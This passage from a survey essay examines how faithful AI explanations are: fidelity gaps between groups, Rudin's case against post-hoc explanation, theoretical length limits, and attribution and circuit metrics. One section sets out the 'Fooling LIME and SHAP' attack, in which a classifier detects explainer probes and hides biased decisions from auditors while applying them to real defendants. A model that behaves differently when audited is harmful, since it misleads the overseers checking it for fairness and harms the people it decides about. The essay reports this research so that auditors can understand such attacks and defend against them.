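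The same problem affects fidelity scores. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a bank's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 95%. If all 50 disagreements fall in one group of 60 people, perhaps those with no credit history in the country, the surrogate disagrees with the model on 83% of that group, and most people in it would receive an explanation of a decision that the model didn't make.

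Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in real data. They trained two kinds of model to predict income, success in the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. They then explained the models with four methods and compared fidelity by sex or race. One measure subtracts the fidelity for the worst-served group from the overall fidelity, which would give 95 − 17 = 78 percentage points for the 1,000 applicants. The other averages the differences in fidelity between all pairs of groups.

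The gaps they found were much smaller than in the invented case but not negligible. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average, and gaps between groups reached 7%. Giving the groups equal weight when training the surrogate, or focusing on the groups with the lowest fidelity, reduced the gaps in some settings but did not remove them. In a simulation, larger gaps could also make decisions less accurate for some groups than for others.

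Errors can cluster in this way even when an explanation method never uses group membership. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines language models that turn attribution scores into prose. The scores come from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features. Smaller language models often got the direction of an effect wrong when the true direction was counterintuitive. In a set of German credit records, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, though it sounds like a drawback. Such values are more common in some social groups, so the errors were too. GPT-4o mini told employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers". None of the 19 disparities between groups occurred in the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, mainly because they handled the difficult values correctly.

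A more controlled test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) applies this design to post-hoc methods. If explanations of one version are less faithful, the difference can't come from the rest of the sentence.

### What a scale of faithfulness needs

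A score of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless explanation would score. If the bank's model rejects 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that rejects everybody, without looking at a single application, already agrees with it 90% of the time. On a scale where that surrogate scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the 95% surrogate scores

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.5$$

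*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a score with the same kind of zero point for methods that reconstruct a network's activations from text. Guessing the same activations for every input scores 0, and recovering them exactly scores 1.

For highlighted words, a scale of faithfulness can use a randomly chosen word as its zero point. Deleting the four words of "Spielberg's film is wonderful" one at a time lowers the toy model's score by 3, 0, 0 and 1, so deleting a random word lowers it by 1 on average. Deleting "wonderful" also lowers it by 1, so if a random word scores 0 on the scale and "Spielberg" scores 1, "wonderful" scores 0. The explanation "The review is favourable because the reviewer calls the film wonderful" cites a word that contributes a quarter of the points, but by this measure it does no better than a randomly chosen word.

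The two figures for that explanation, a quarter and zero, also show that measuring degrees of faithfulness requires deciding what to reward. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), on networks that classify graphs, defines a "degree of faithfulness" as the harmonic mean of sufficiency (the explanation alone preserves the prediction) and necessity (changing the explanation alters the prediction). With sufficiency 0.9 and necessity 0.1, an ordinary average would give 0.5, but the harmonic mean gives 0.18, and it is zero if either score is zero. Suppose a network checks whether a graph contains any connections. If the graph has several, pointing to one fully justifies the prediction, but deleting that one changes nothing, so this explanation has a degree of zero. That score is reasonable if an explanation should list every cause, but harsh if one sufficient reason is enough.

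Matton and colleagues score self-explanations on each question by correlating the concepts' effects on the answers with how often the explanations cite them. Correlation doesn't depend on absolute levels, so if the explanations cite a decisive concept 60% of the time and several irrelevant ones 50% of the time, the correlation is a perfect 1. Their score for a whole dataset is the mean over its questions, so it can hide a group of badly explained questions, just as the 95% hides the 60 applicants.

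Faithfulness scores may also not be comparable across inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* counts one measure as a faithful reconstruction of another if it only shifts the scores and multiplies them by a positive number, and both adjustments may differ from input to input. This preserves the ranking of explanations for any one input, but a score of 0.6 can mean different things for different inputs. Averaging scores over many inputs therefore makes sense only after fixing a common zero and unit.

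Some researchers keep the yes-or-no definition but score how likely an explanation is to meet it. *SIFT* (2026) defines a language model's written reasoning as faithful if the computation it describes produced the answer, and as unfaithful otherwise. Since nobody can observe this directly, a detector scores how likely the reasoning is to be faithful, from 0 to 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no label. A score of 0.7 is a level of confidence, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the reasoning is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for measures of both extent and likelihood, and the two are easy to confuse when both run from 0 to 1. The binary definition also handles mixed cases badly, because reasoning in which only nine of ten written steps contributed to the answer still gets a single label.

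Other proposals offer statistical guarantees. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) would accept explanations only under conditions where a lower bound on their faithfulness stays above a threshold and an upper bound on their instability stays below a limit. This is better than using an average alone because it accounts for uncertainty in the measurement. But where gradients are unstable, the paper would instead certify explanations by their agreement with expert annotations, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

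*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) trains one network to select a few concepts from an input, such as parts of an image, and another to classify the input from those concepts alone. It trains a third to select concepts that mislead the classifier. The paper calls the explanations faithful if the classifier rarely fails on the first network's selections, is rarely misled by the third's, and the data meet certain conditions. It says this is not a causal guarantee. Low error rates show that the selected concepts carry reliable information about the right answer, which is weaker than showing that they caused it.

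No statistical method can choose the threshold, because it depends on how people will use the explanation. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors and reports the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would remove the full 4. If the figure for credit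 use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The notice may therefore report the shares faithfully and still be inadequate for finding errors. Raising the required faithfulness score would not help, because that score does not measure how well the notice serves this purpose.

### Does "partly faithful" excuse weak methods?

If faithfulness is a matter of degree, developers can make a weak method look good. They can choose a neighbourhood in which the surrogate fits, report an average that hides the worst group, and describe the result as 95% faithful. Günther and colleagues strengthen this objection by showing that an explanation can be completely correct at its own input and still reveal nothing more about the model. They doubt that current local methods could satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right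 to an explanation. Because such methods are imperfect, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on people in 2019 to stop using them for high-stakes decisions.

A strict standard, though, would reject good approximations along with bad ones and give no help in choosing between them. Approximate explanations can also be useful to people who can check them. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer can check this by looking at the data or deleting the word, so the explanation doesn't need exact weights. An applicant refused by a model usually can't run it again, and so needs a much stronger guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

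The objection does hold against a percentage reported alone. A claim of partial faithfulness should state which inputs it covers, what a worthless explanation would score and the result for the group it fits worst, so that someone else can refute it. The surrogate for the 1,000 applicants would meet a requirement of 90% agreement overall, but not in every group of at least 50 people.

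## Can an after-the-fact explanation be fully faithful to a black box?

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would meet a strict standard of faithfulness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper that a journal published in 2019, had already made a stronger claim: "Explanations must be wrong." Her target is the *black box*, a model that is either too complicated for any person to understand or secret because a company owns it. Her argument has four steps:

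1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that people can understand and that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If this explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
3. People would then understand the black box too, and wouldn't need it, because they could use the explanation instead.
4. But the black box is too complicated to understand. The explanation therefore can't be completely faithful, and it may misrepresent the model for some inputs.

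The last step doesn't apply to a model that is a black box only because it is secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, would be readable if its owner published it. If so, an outsider who reconstructed it exactly would have a perfect explanation.

Her practical worry is that nobody knows which explanations are wrong. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a defendant can't tell whether their own explanation is among the 10% that are wrong.

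A surrogate can also match a model's output while using different reasoning. Rudin imagines a model that predicts whether people will be arrested again after leaving prison, using age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That rule misdescribes how the model makes its predictions. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

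### A rule that matches a network exactly

The step from "completely faithful" to "equal" needs more support. Suppose a network with 10,000 parameters takes a person's age and always correctly answers whether the age is above 18. The rule "yes if the age is above 18, otherwise no" gives the same answer for every age, so its fidelity is 100%, but it isn't equal to the network. The network might, for instance, store the age twice and compare the average of the two copies with 18. If an experimenter overwrites one copy with 0 while the network processes the age 30, the average falls to 15 and the answer changes to "no", which nobody could have predicted from the rule.

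If "equal" means giving the same outputs, the rule equals the network but is also easy to understand. Rudin's advice still works here, since anyone could replace the network with the rule. But to conclude that explanations of real black boxes must be wrong, she must also assume that nothing simple enough for people to understand gives the same outputs as the black boxes they actually use.

If "equal" means carrying out the same calculation, the rule isn't completely faithful, because it leaves out the two copies. But it still describes the network's answers correctly, so the omission doesn't make it false. Rudin would then need the premise that an explanation is wrong unless it describes the whole mechanism. Her argument would also work under the model assumption Jacovi and Goldberg described, that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Rudin can't use that assumption,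 because she argues that a surrogate can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features.

Some researchers aim for exact agreement between a surrogate and the model it explains. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require the surrogate to match the model's output on every input in the domain of interest. It calls them "faithful surrogate" methods, though they guarantee only perfect fidelity.

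### How short can an accurate explanation be?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers a mathematical version of Rudin's claim. Rao treats both the model $f$ and the explanation $g$ as functions from inputs to outputs, and measures how complicated each is by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The main theorem is that if

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

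then $g$ and $f$ disagree on at least one input. The constant $c$ allows for differences between programming languages. The proof is short. If $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and it would be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

This supplies Rudin's missing premise only for models whose outputs no short program can produce. It does not apply to the age network, because $K$ depends on what the network computes and not on its number of parameters. A short program can also be hard to understand, so $K$ is an imperfect measure of readability.

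The theorem also gives little idea of how many errors to expect, since one disagreement among billions of inputs satisfies it. Rao further claims that the average error must be above zero, but this is false if the model is complicated only for inputs that never occur, such as ages above 200.

Larger errors are unavoidable for a model with no pattern. Suppose a coin toss decided the model's yes-or-no answer to each of $N$ inputs, so that a full description takes about $N$ bits. Rao's proof shows that almost any explanation up to about 18% of that length must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for almost any explanation shorter than the full description, which is too strong. An explanation could record 90% of the answers and guess the rest, and it would be wrong on only about 5% of the inputs.

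The correct trade-off comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies the fewest bits that can describe something with a given average error. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) is a tutorial on the case of coin tosses. For a fair coin, the standard formula for the fewest bits per toss, with a share $D$ of errors, is

$$R(D) = 1 + D\log_2 D + (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

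This gives the following limits:

| Length of the explanation, as a share of the full description | Smallest possible share of errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.3% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so even the shortest of these explanations does better than chance. Real models should be much easier to compress than coin tosses, because developers train them on data with patterns.

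Rao shows how long an explanation of a smooth function might have to be. The explanation divides each of $d$ inputs into $m$ intervals and records one output for each of the resulting $m^d$ boxes. With ten intervals per input, three inputs need 1,000 values and 20 inputs need $10^{20}$. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are very hard to explain. But a different kind of explanation may be shorter. For example, a function that always returns the same number is smooth, and one value describes it however many inputs it has.

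*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) comes closer to what Rudin needs, because it connects a model's complexity to that of its task. It proves that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable and completely faithful. The paper leaves the limits on less faithful explanations to future work. Someone would also have to show that a given task, such as predicting reoffending, is complex enough for the result to apply.

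Little direct evidence exists on how the length of an explanation grows with the size of the model. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) studied formulas that a program had fitted to data, and measured how detailed a verbal description had to be to convey each formula faithfully. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28. The formulas had between 3 and 17 parts, so we can infer almost nothing about large networks from this result.

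Features that carry overlapping information are another obstacle, besides length. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

### Can an incomplete or false explanation be good enough?

An explanation can be true without being complete. A bank might tell an applicant that they would have qualified for a loan if they had owed 1,000 dollars less. This explanation reveals very little about the model, but the bank can check it by running the model once more.

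Rudin, who discusses this example, objects that such statements don't help people combine the model's output with what else they know. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to consider it separately. A judge with a readable model could see that this factor was missing, but a true statement about the defendant's age wouldn't reveal it. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps for images. In one example, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a flute. Both maps may correctly mark the part of the image that the network uses, but neither shows what the network does with it.

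A surrogate's average fidelity doesn't show whether a particular statement is true either. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) finds that a surrogate can fit a neighbourhood well on average and still be unreliable for inputs that share the features in its explanation, which are the inputs a user is thinking about. Some partial explanations are true, which refutes the claim that explanations "must be wrong", but people still need a way to check the statement they receive.

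In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher defends explanations that are partly false. He restates the critics' case as three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the black box, it doesn't match all of the black box's outputs, and an explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give people much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false.

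One of his examples is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It treats molecules as if they didn't interact. They do, and a more accurate equation allows for it, but a student who learns the simple law still comes to understand something about gases. Fleisher's other example concerns vampire bats, which feed blood to bats that have failed to find any. Biologists model this with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the model shows how sharing can benefit each bat in the long run.

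Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*. Fleisher thinks they make a model simple enough to grasp, mark factors that make no real difference by setting them to zero, and isolate one causal pattern among many. He sees all three in LIME, which replaces a network with a weighted sum, greys out the parts of an image that hardly affect the answer, and considers only small changes to the input. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also replies to Rudin that science has never required strict truth, and tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

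Rudin's recidivism rule shows why that separation is necessary. The rule is simple and gives no weight to age and criminal history, the factors the model uses. Fleisher can reject it because he defines causes by interventions, and changing a person's race while keeping their age and criminal history fixed would not change the prediction. His defence therefore covers only surrogates that pass a causal test, and high fidelity alone doesn't show that a surrogate passes it.

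Rudin's side can also answer that the comparison with science is too generous to surrogates. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, but the user of a surrogate usually doesn't know when the surrogate fails. A court can also replace a black box with a simpler model, while biologists can't replace bats with simpler animals. The point about replacement holds only where the simpler model is accurate enough, and Fleisher is mainly defending surrogates for tasks where it isn't.

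Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts explanations that are neither complete nor realistic, as long as they help people judge whether a decision was justified. He argues that it is often enough for an explanation to resemble the reasons people give, in terms of beliefs and goals, and to let people track the system's behaviour. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's move, which requires no knowledge of its circuits, is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, and to expect one of the best few moves.

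The recidivism rule is a difficult case for Zerilli too. It resembles a human reason and tracks the predictions fairly well, but anyone who relied on it would criticize the model for something it didn't do. His standard can exclude the rule only if it requires an explanation to track the predictions in less common cases too, such as older Black defendants with no record and young white defendants with long ones.

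### A classifier that fools its explainers

Rudin's argument concludes that a surrogate may be wrong for some inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can choose which ones. Like LIME, SHAP tests a model on altered copies of an input, which it makes by filling in some values from background examples. The copies are often unlike the record of any real person, so a developer can train a detector to recognise them and then build the classifier

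$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is biased and $\psi$ is harmless. Real people get the biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly probe the harmless part.

Slack and colleagues tried this on COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Their $f$ labelled African-American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Their $\psi$ used only an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight for the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP, but it still moved race out of first place for 84% of the defendants. The classifier built to fool LIME gave the same label as $f$ on every real record in the test set, and the one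 built to fool SHAP did so on 91%. The attack also worked on data about crime in US communities and about German borrowers, but the SHAP version matched $f$ on only 75% and 80% of those records, respectively.

The attack needs a good detector, and against LIME it worked only when the detector's F1 score was above about 0.8. The developer must also know which method the auditor will use, because classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. An auditor who counted the predictions for real defendants by race would have noticed the bias. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on LIME or SHAP to certify that a classifier is fair, but not against every test of a black box.

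Fleisher conceded in 2022 that vulnerability to such attacks, and disagreements between LIME and SHAP, were reasons to doubt many current uses of these methods. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, when *SHLIME* addressed the same attack and used Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results for comparison.

### Does a readable model avoid the problem?

Rudin recommends building a model that people can read from the start. One example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that produces short lists of rules. Its model for the Florida data predicts an arrest within two years if the person

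- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS searches for the list with the smallest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

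If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) of containing at least one mistake.

Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but she allows that there may be some. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. Fleisher notes that many developers believe neural networks have a large advantage in recognising images and translating text.

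The rule list can replace COMPAS but doesn't explain it, because two models with the same error rates can be wrong about different people. Someone COMPAS has labelled high-risk can't learn why from the list.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting Rudin's recommendation uncritically. They argue that researchers should test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as they would any post-hoc explanation. Researchers had considered attention inherently interpretable until experiments in 2019 cast doubt on that view.

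Rudin's side has a good answer for the CORELS list. Its three rules are the entire program, and a defendant can apply them by hand, so the only thing left to check is whether the court's software runs them. The answer is weaker for other models that she would call interpretable. Her definition includes models that merely obey a known constraint, such as that predicted risk never falls as the number of arrests rises. A network with a million weights could satisfy this constraint and still be unreadable. Zerilli points out that even a list of rules can be too long for a person to take in at once.

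### Explanations of a network's internals

Rudin's argument is about separate models that imitate a black box. Researchers can study a network's activations without building such a model, so the argument doesn't show that their explanations must be wrong. For example, the explanation "the network averages two copies of the age" is true of the age network, and an experimenter can confirm it by overwriting one copy. Rao's theorem doesn't rule out such explanations either, because it covers only the function the network computes, not how the network computes it.

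The limit on length also applies to an account of the internals that is meant to be complete. If a reader could work out every output from the account, the account would amount to a program for the model's function, so it couldn't be shorter than the shortest such program. A one-page account of an entire language model is therefore almost certainly incomplete or wrong somewhere.

Narrower claims avoid this limit. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped "antonym" for "synonym" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they tested a claim about one step in the model's response to one prompt, and that claim could be true whatever the rest of the network was doing. Rudin's complaint about heat maps still applies to some of this work, because a list of the neurons that matter for an answer shows where the network computes it but not how.

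## Do researchers mean the same thing by faithfulness?

Researchers report faithfulness as a correlation, a squared error, a fall in probability or a share of recovered performance, depending on the kind of explanation. These numbers measure different relations between an explanation and a model, so the same explanation can get a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on another.

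An invented example shows how this happens. A model outputs 1 ("yes") if a text contains word A or word B, and 0 otherwise. It is given a text that contains only those two words, and someone explains its output as "yes, because of A".

### Scores for parts of the input

A feature attribution gives each part $i$ of an input a score $\phi_i$. To test such scores, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, pick a set $S$ of parts, replace them with a neutral baseline value and record how far the output falls. They repeat this for many sets of the same size and compute

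$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the original output and $f(x_{\setminus S})$ is the output after the replacement. The correlation is 1 when a graph of the falls against the summed scores is a rising straight line. The baseline is a choice too. Bhatt and colleagues mention the average of the training data, or an input for which the output is about zero.

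A correlation does not depend on units or starting levels. Deleting the words of "Spielberg's film is wonderful" one at a time lowers the toy film-review model's score by 3, 0, 0 and 1. The attribution 3, 0, 0, 1 has a correlation of 1 with these drops, and so does 13, 10, 10, 11, which gives ten points each to "film" and "is".

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use an average squared error instead, which they call infidelity:

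$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set that the researcher chooses. $I^{\top}\phi$ is the fall in the output that the scores predict, and the rest of the inner bracket is the actual fall. The best possible infidelity is zero. If the changes are single-word deletions, the attribution 13, 10, 10, 11 is wrong by 10 for every word, so its infidelity is 100. An attribution that gives 1 to "wonderful" and 0 to the other words is wrong by 3 for one word in four, so its infidelity is 9/4 = 2.25, but its correlation is 0. The inflated scores therefore do better on correlation but worse on infidelity than the scores that leave out Spielberg.

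A perfect infidelity of zero still depends on the choice of changes. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known attribution methods are each optimal for some choice:

- For tiny changes to one part at a time, the best scores approach the gradient.
- For deletions of one part at a time, the best score for each part is the effect of deleting it.
- For deletions of groups of parts, with a particular weighting of the groups, the best scores are the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

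A researcher's choice of changes may therefore determine which method scores best. Some choices have reasons that don't depend on which method they favour. For images, Yeh and colleagues propose removing whole squares, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

In the A-or-B model, deleting either word alone changes nothing. If the test uses single deletions, an attribution of zero to both words therefore has a perfect infidelity of 0, though it suggests that neither word mattered. The explanation "because of A", written as 1 for A and 0 for B, gets 0.5. If the test deletes both words together, the output falls by 1, so any attribution that sums to 1 has an infidelity of 0. That includes "because of A", "because of B" and the absurd attribution of 5 to A and −4 to B. The correlation is undefined in either test because the output changes don't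 vary. Both single deletions have the same effect, and there is only one way to delete both words.

### Words that suffice and words that matter

A rationale marks words without scoring them, so it doesn't predict the size of any change. Researchers usually test it with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Here $f$ is the probability of the model's answer, $x_R$ is the text with only the marked words $R$, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without them. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good:

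$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

Suppose the rationale in the A-or-B model is the single word A. A alone keeps the output at 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. Removing A also leaves the output at 1, because B remains, so comprehensiveness is 0 too, which is the worst possible result for this model. A is enough to produce the output in this text, but the output does not depend on it.

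Marking both words gives perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It would also give perfect scores for a model that outputs 1 only if A *and* B are present, since that model too outputs 1 with both words and 0 with neither. So perfect scores on both measures don't show how the marked words combine.

The measures can also disagree about which of several explanations is best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a model with four features whose output is 20 when all of them are present. Adding a feature never lowers the output. The paper compares three attributions and treats the two highest-scoring features of each as a rationale:

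| Two highest-scoring features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, as the attribution in the top row correctly shows. Yet features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, because most of feature 1's effect depends on other features. The top row is the better choice for someone who wants to know the effect of correcting a single entry in a loan application, and the middle row for someone who wants a short excerpt that justifies the answer.

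### What a circuit has to reproduce

To test a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network (*ablation*) and compare the output with the intact network's.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to end a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score the network gives a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

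The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others steer a final group of heads away from "John", and this group copies the remaining name to the output.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the faithfulness score for this circuit as the percentage of the logit difference that it recovers. If the difference is 4.0 for the intact network and 3.3 with only the circuit running, the score is 82.5%. But suppose the difference is still 0.5 with every component off. An empty circuit would then score 12.5%. Subtracting this starting level puts the empty circuit at 0 and the intact network at 1:

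$$\frac{\text{circuit} - \text{all off}}{\text{intact} - \text{all off}} = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

A score of 1 doesn't make a circuit a good explanation. The whole network scores 1 as a circuit of itself, and a circuit that leaves out half of the mechanism can also score 1 if the other half can perform the task alone. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. A circuit is *complete* if it contains all the components the network uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains no irrelevant ones. Their circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

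(Researchers on attribution use "completeness" for something else. There it means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.)

Suppose the A-or-B model has one internal path that detects A and another that detects B, and the input contains both. The full model outputs 1 ("yes"), and the model with both paths off outputs 0. A circuit with only A's path also outputs 1, so its faithfulness is 1, but it is incomplete because it leaves out B's path. An experimenter can reveal the missing path by switching off A's path in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then outputs 0, but the full model still outputs 1.

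Adding B's path makes the circuit complete. But removing either path alone changes nothing, so a careless test of minimality would discard one of them. The test has to switch off A's path before checking whether B's path matters.

GPT-2 has redundant parts as well. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that don't normally copy the name to the output but start doing so when an experimenter switches off the regular heads. In the A-or-B model, by contrast, both paths are active without any intervention. Whether an explanation should include the backup heads depends on whether it is meant to describe what the network did or what it would do if some components failed.

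The 26 heads also depend on components outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the network's MLP layers, which process each position separately, running during their experiments. When they switched off every MLP layer after the first, GPT-2 could no longer do the task. The score therefore measures how well the chosen heads replace all the heads, not the whole network.

### Switching a component off

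Miller and colleagues describe six choices that an ablation experiment involves:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or single neurons;
- whether to change a component's output for the whole network, for one connection or along one complete path;
- what value to put in place of the original one;
- at which positions in the text to do this;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a run on an altered input;
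- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about method. In their own tests, which included the circuit of Wang and colleagues, seemingly insignificant changes in method greatly changed the scores. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

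The last choice alone can change a circuit's score from the best to the worst. Suppose a circuit contains only A's path. One test switches off everything outside the circuit. The output stays at 1, so the circuit keeps all of the model's performance. Another test switches off the circuit itself and gives it a good score if the performance disappears. The performance remains because B's path is still running, so the same circuit fails completely. The first test corresponds to sufficiency for rationales, and the second to comprehensiveness.

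The replacement value matters because no single value means "off" inside a network. Setting a component's output to zero is simple, but later components may rely on its usual average, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps information about the grammar and removes information about which name to copy. Averages over the original sentences would have kept information they needed to remove, such as the fact that one name occurs twice. In the A-or-B model, if every sentence used for the average contains B, then "switching off" B's path leaves a value that means "B is present", so the output stays at 1 even with both paths off.

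Faithfulness scores also depend on the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one version of the names task and tested them on others, such as passive sentences and sentences with three people, and the scores changed with the version. A statement like "this circuit is 80% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method and the test sentences.

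### Imitating a network in readable parts

Researchers can also build a *replacement model*, which imitates a network but consists of parts that people can inspect. Lindsey and colleagues replaced some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's layers with readable features, and used the resulting model to draw their graph of how Haiku gets from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that researchers count a readable replacement for a model as faithful if its outputs match the original's. The simplest such score is fidelity, but even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the replacement works the same way as the original, because its readable parts may correspond to nothing in the original.

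Suppose the A-or-B model gives A and B a value of 1 each, adds the values of the words it finds, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. A replacement model checks for A first, and checks for B only if A is missing. The two models always give the same output, but a researcher who read the replacement would conclude that B played no part in the original's answer for a text with both words. If an experimenter changes B's value in the original to −5, the total falls to −4 and the output changes to "no", which shows that B did play a part.

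Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the original Claude model. They suppressed the "Texas" feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", as the replacement model had predicted. This is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, because the original model would probably have answered something else if the graph had misdescribed this step.

The feature the experimenters changed belongs to the replacement, so the original may not represent "Texas" as a separate item. The result also doesn't show that "Texas" was the only route to the answer, because the model might associate "Dallas" directly with "Austin" too, just as B's path runs alongside A's. Drawing such a graph takes a lot of human work for each prompt, so researchers can use this method to check only a tiny fraction of what a model does.

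### Faithful to which system?

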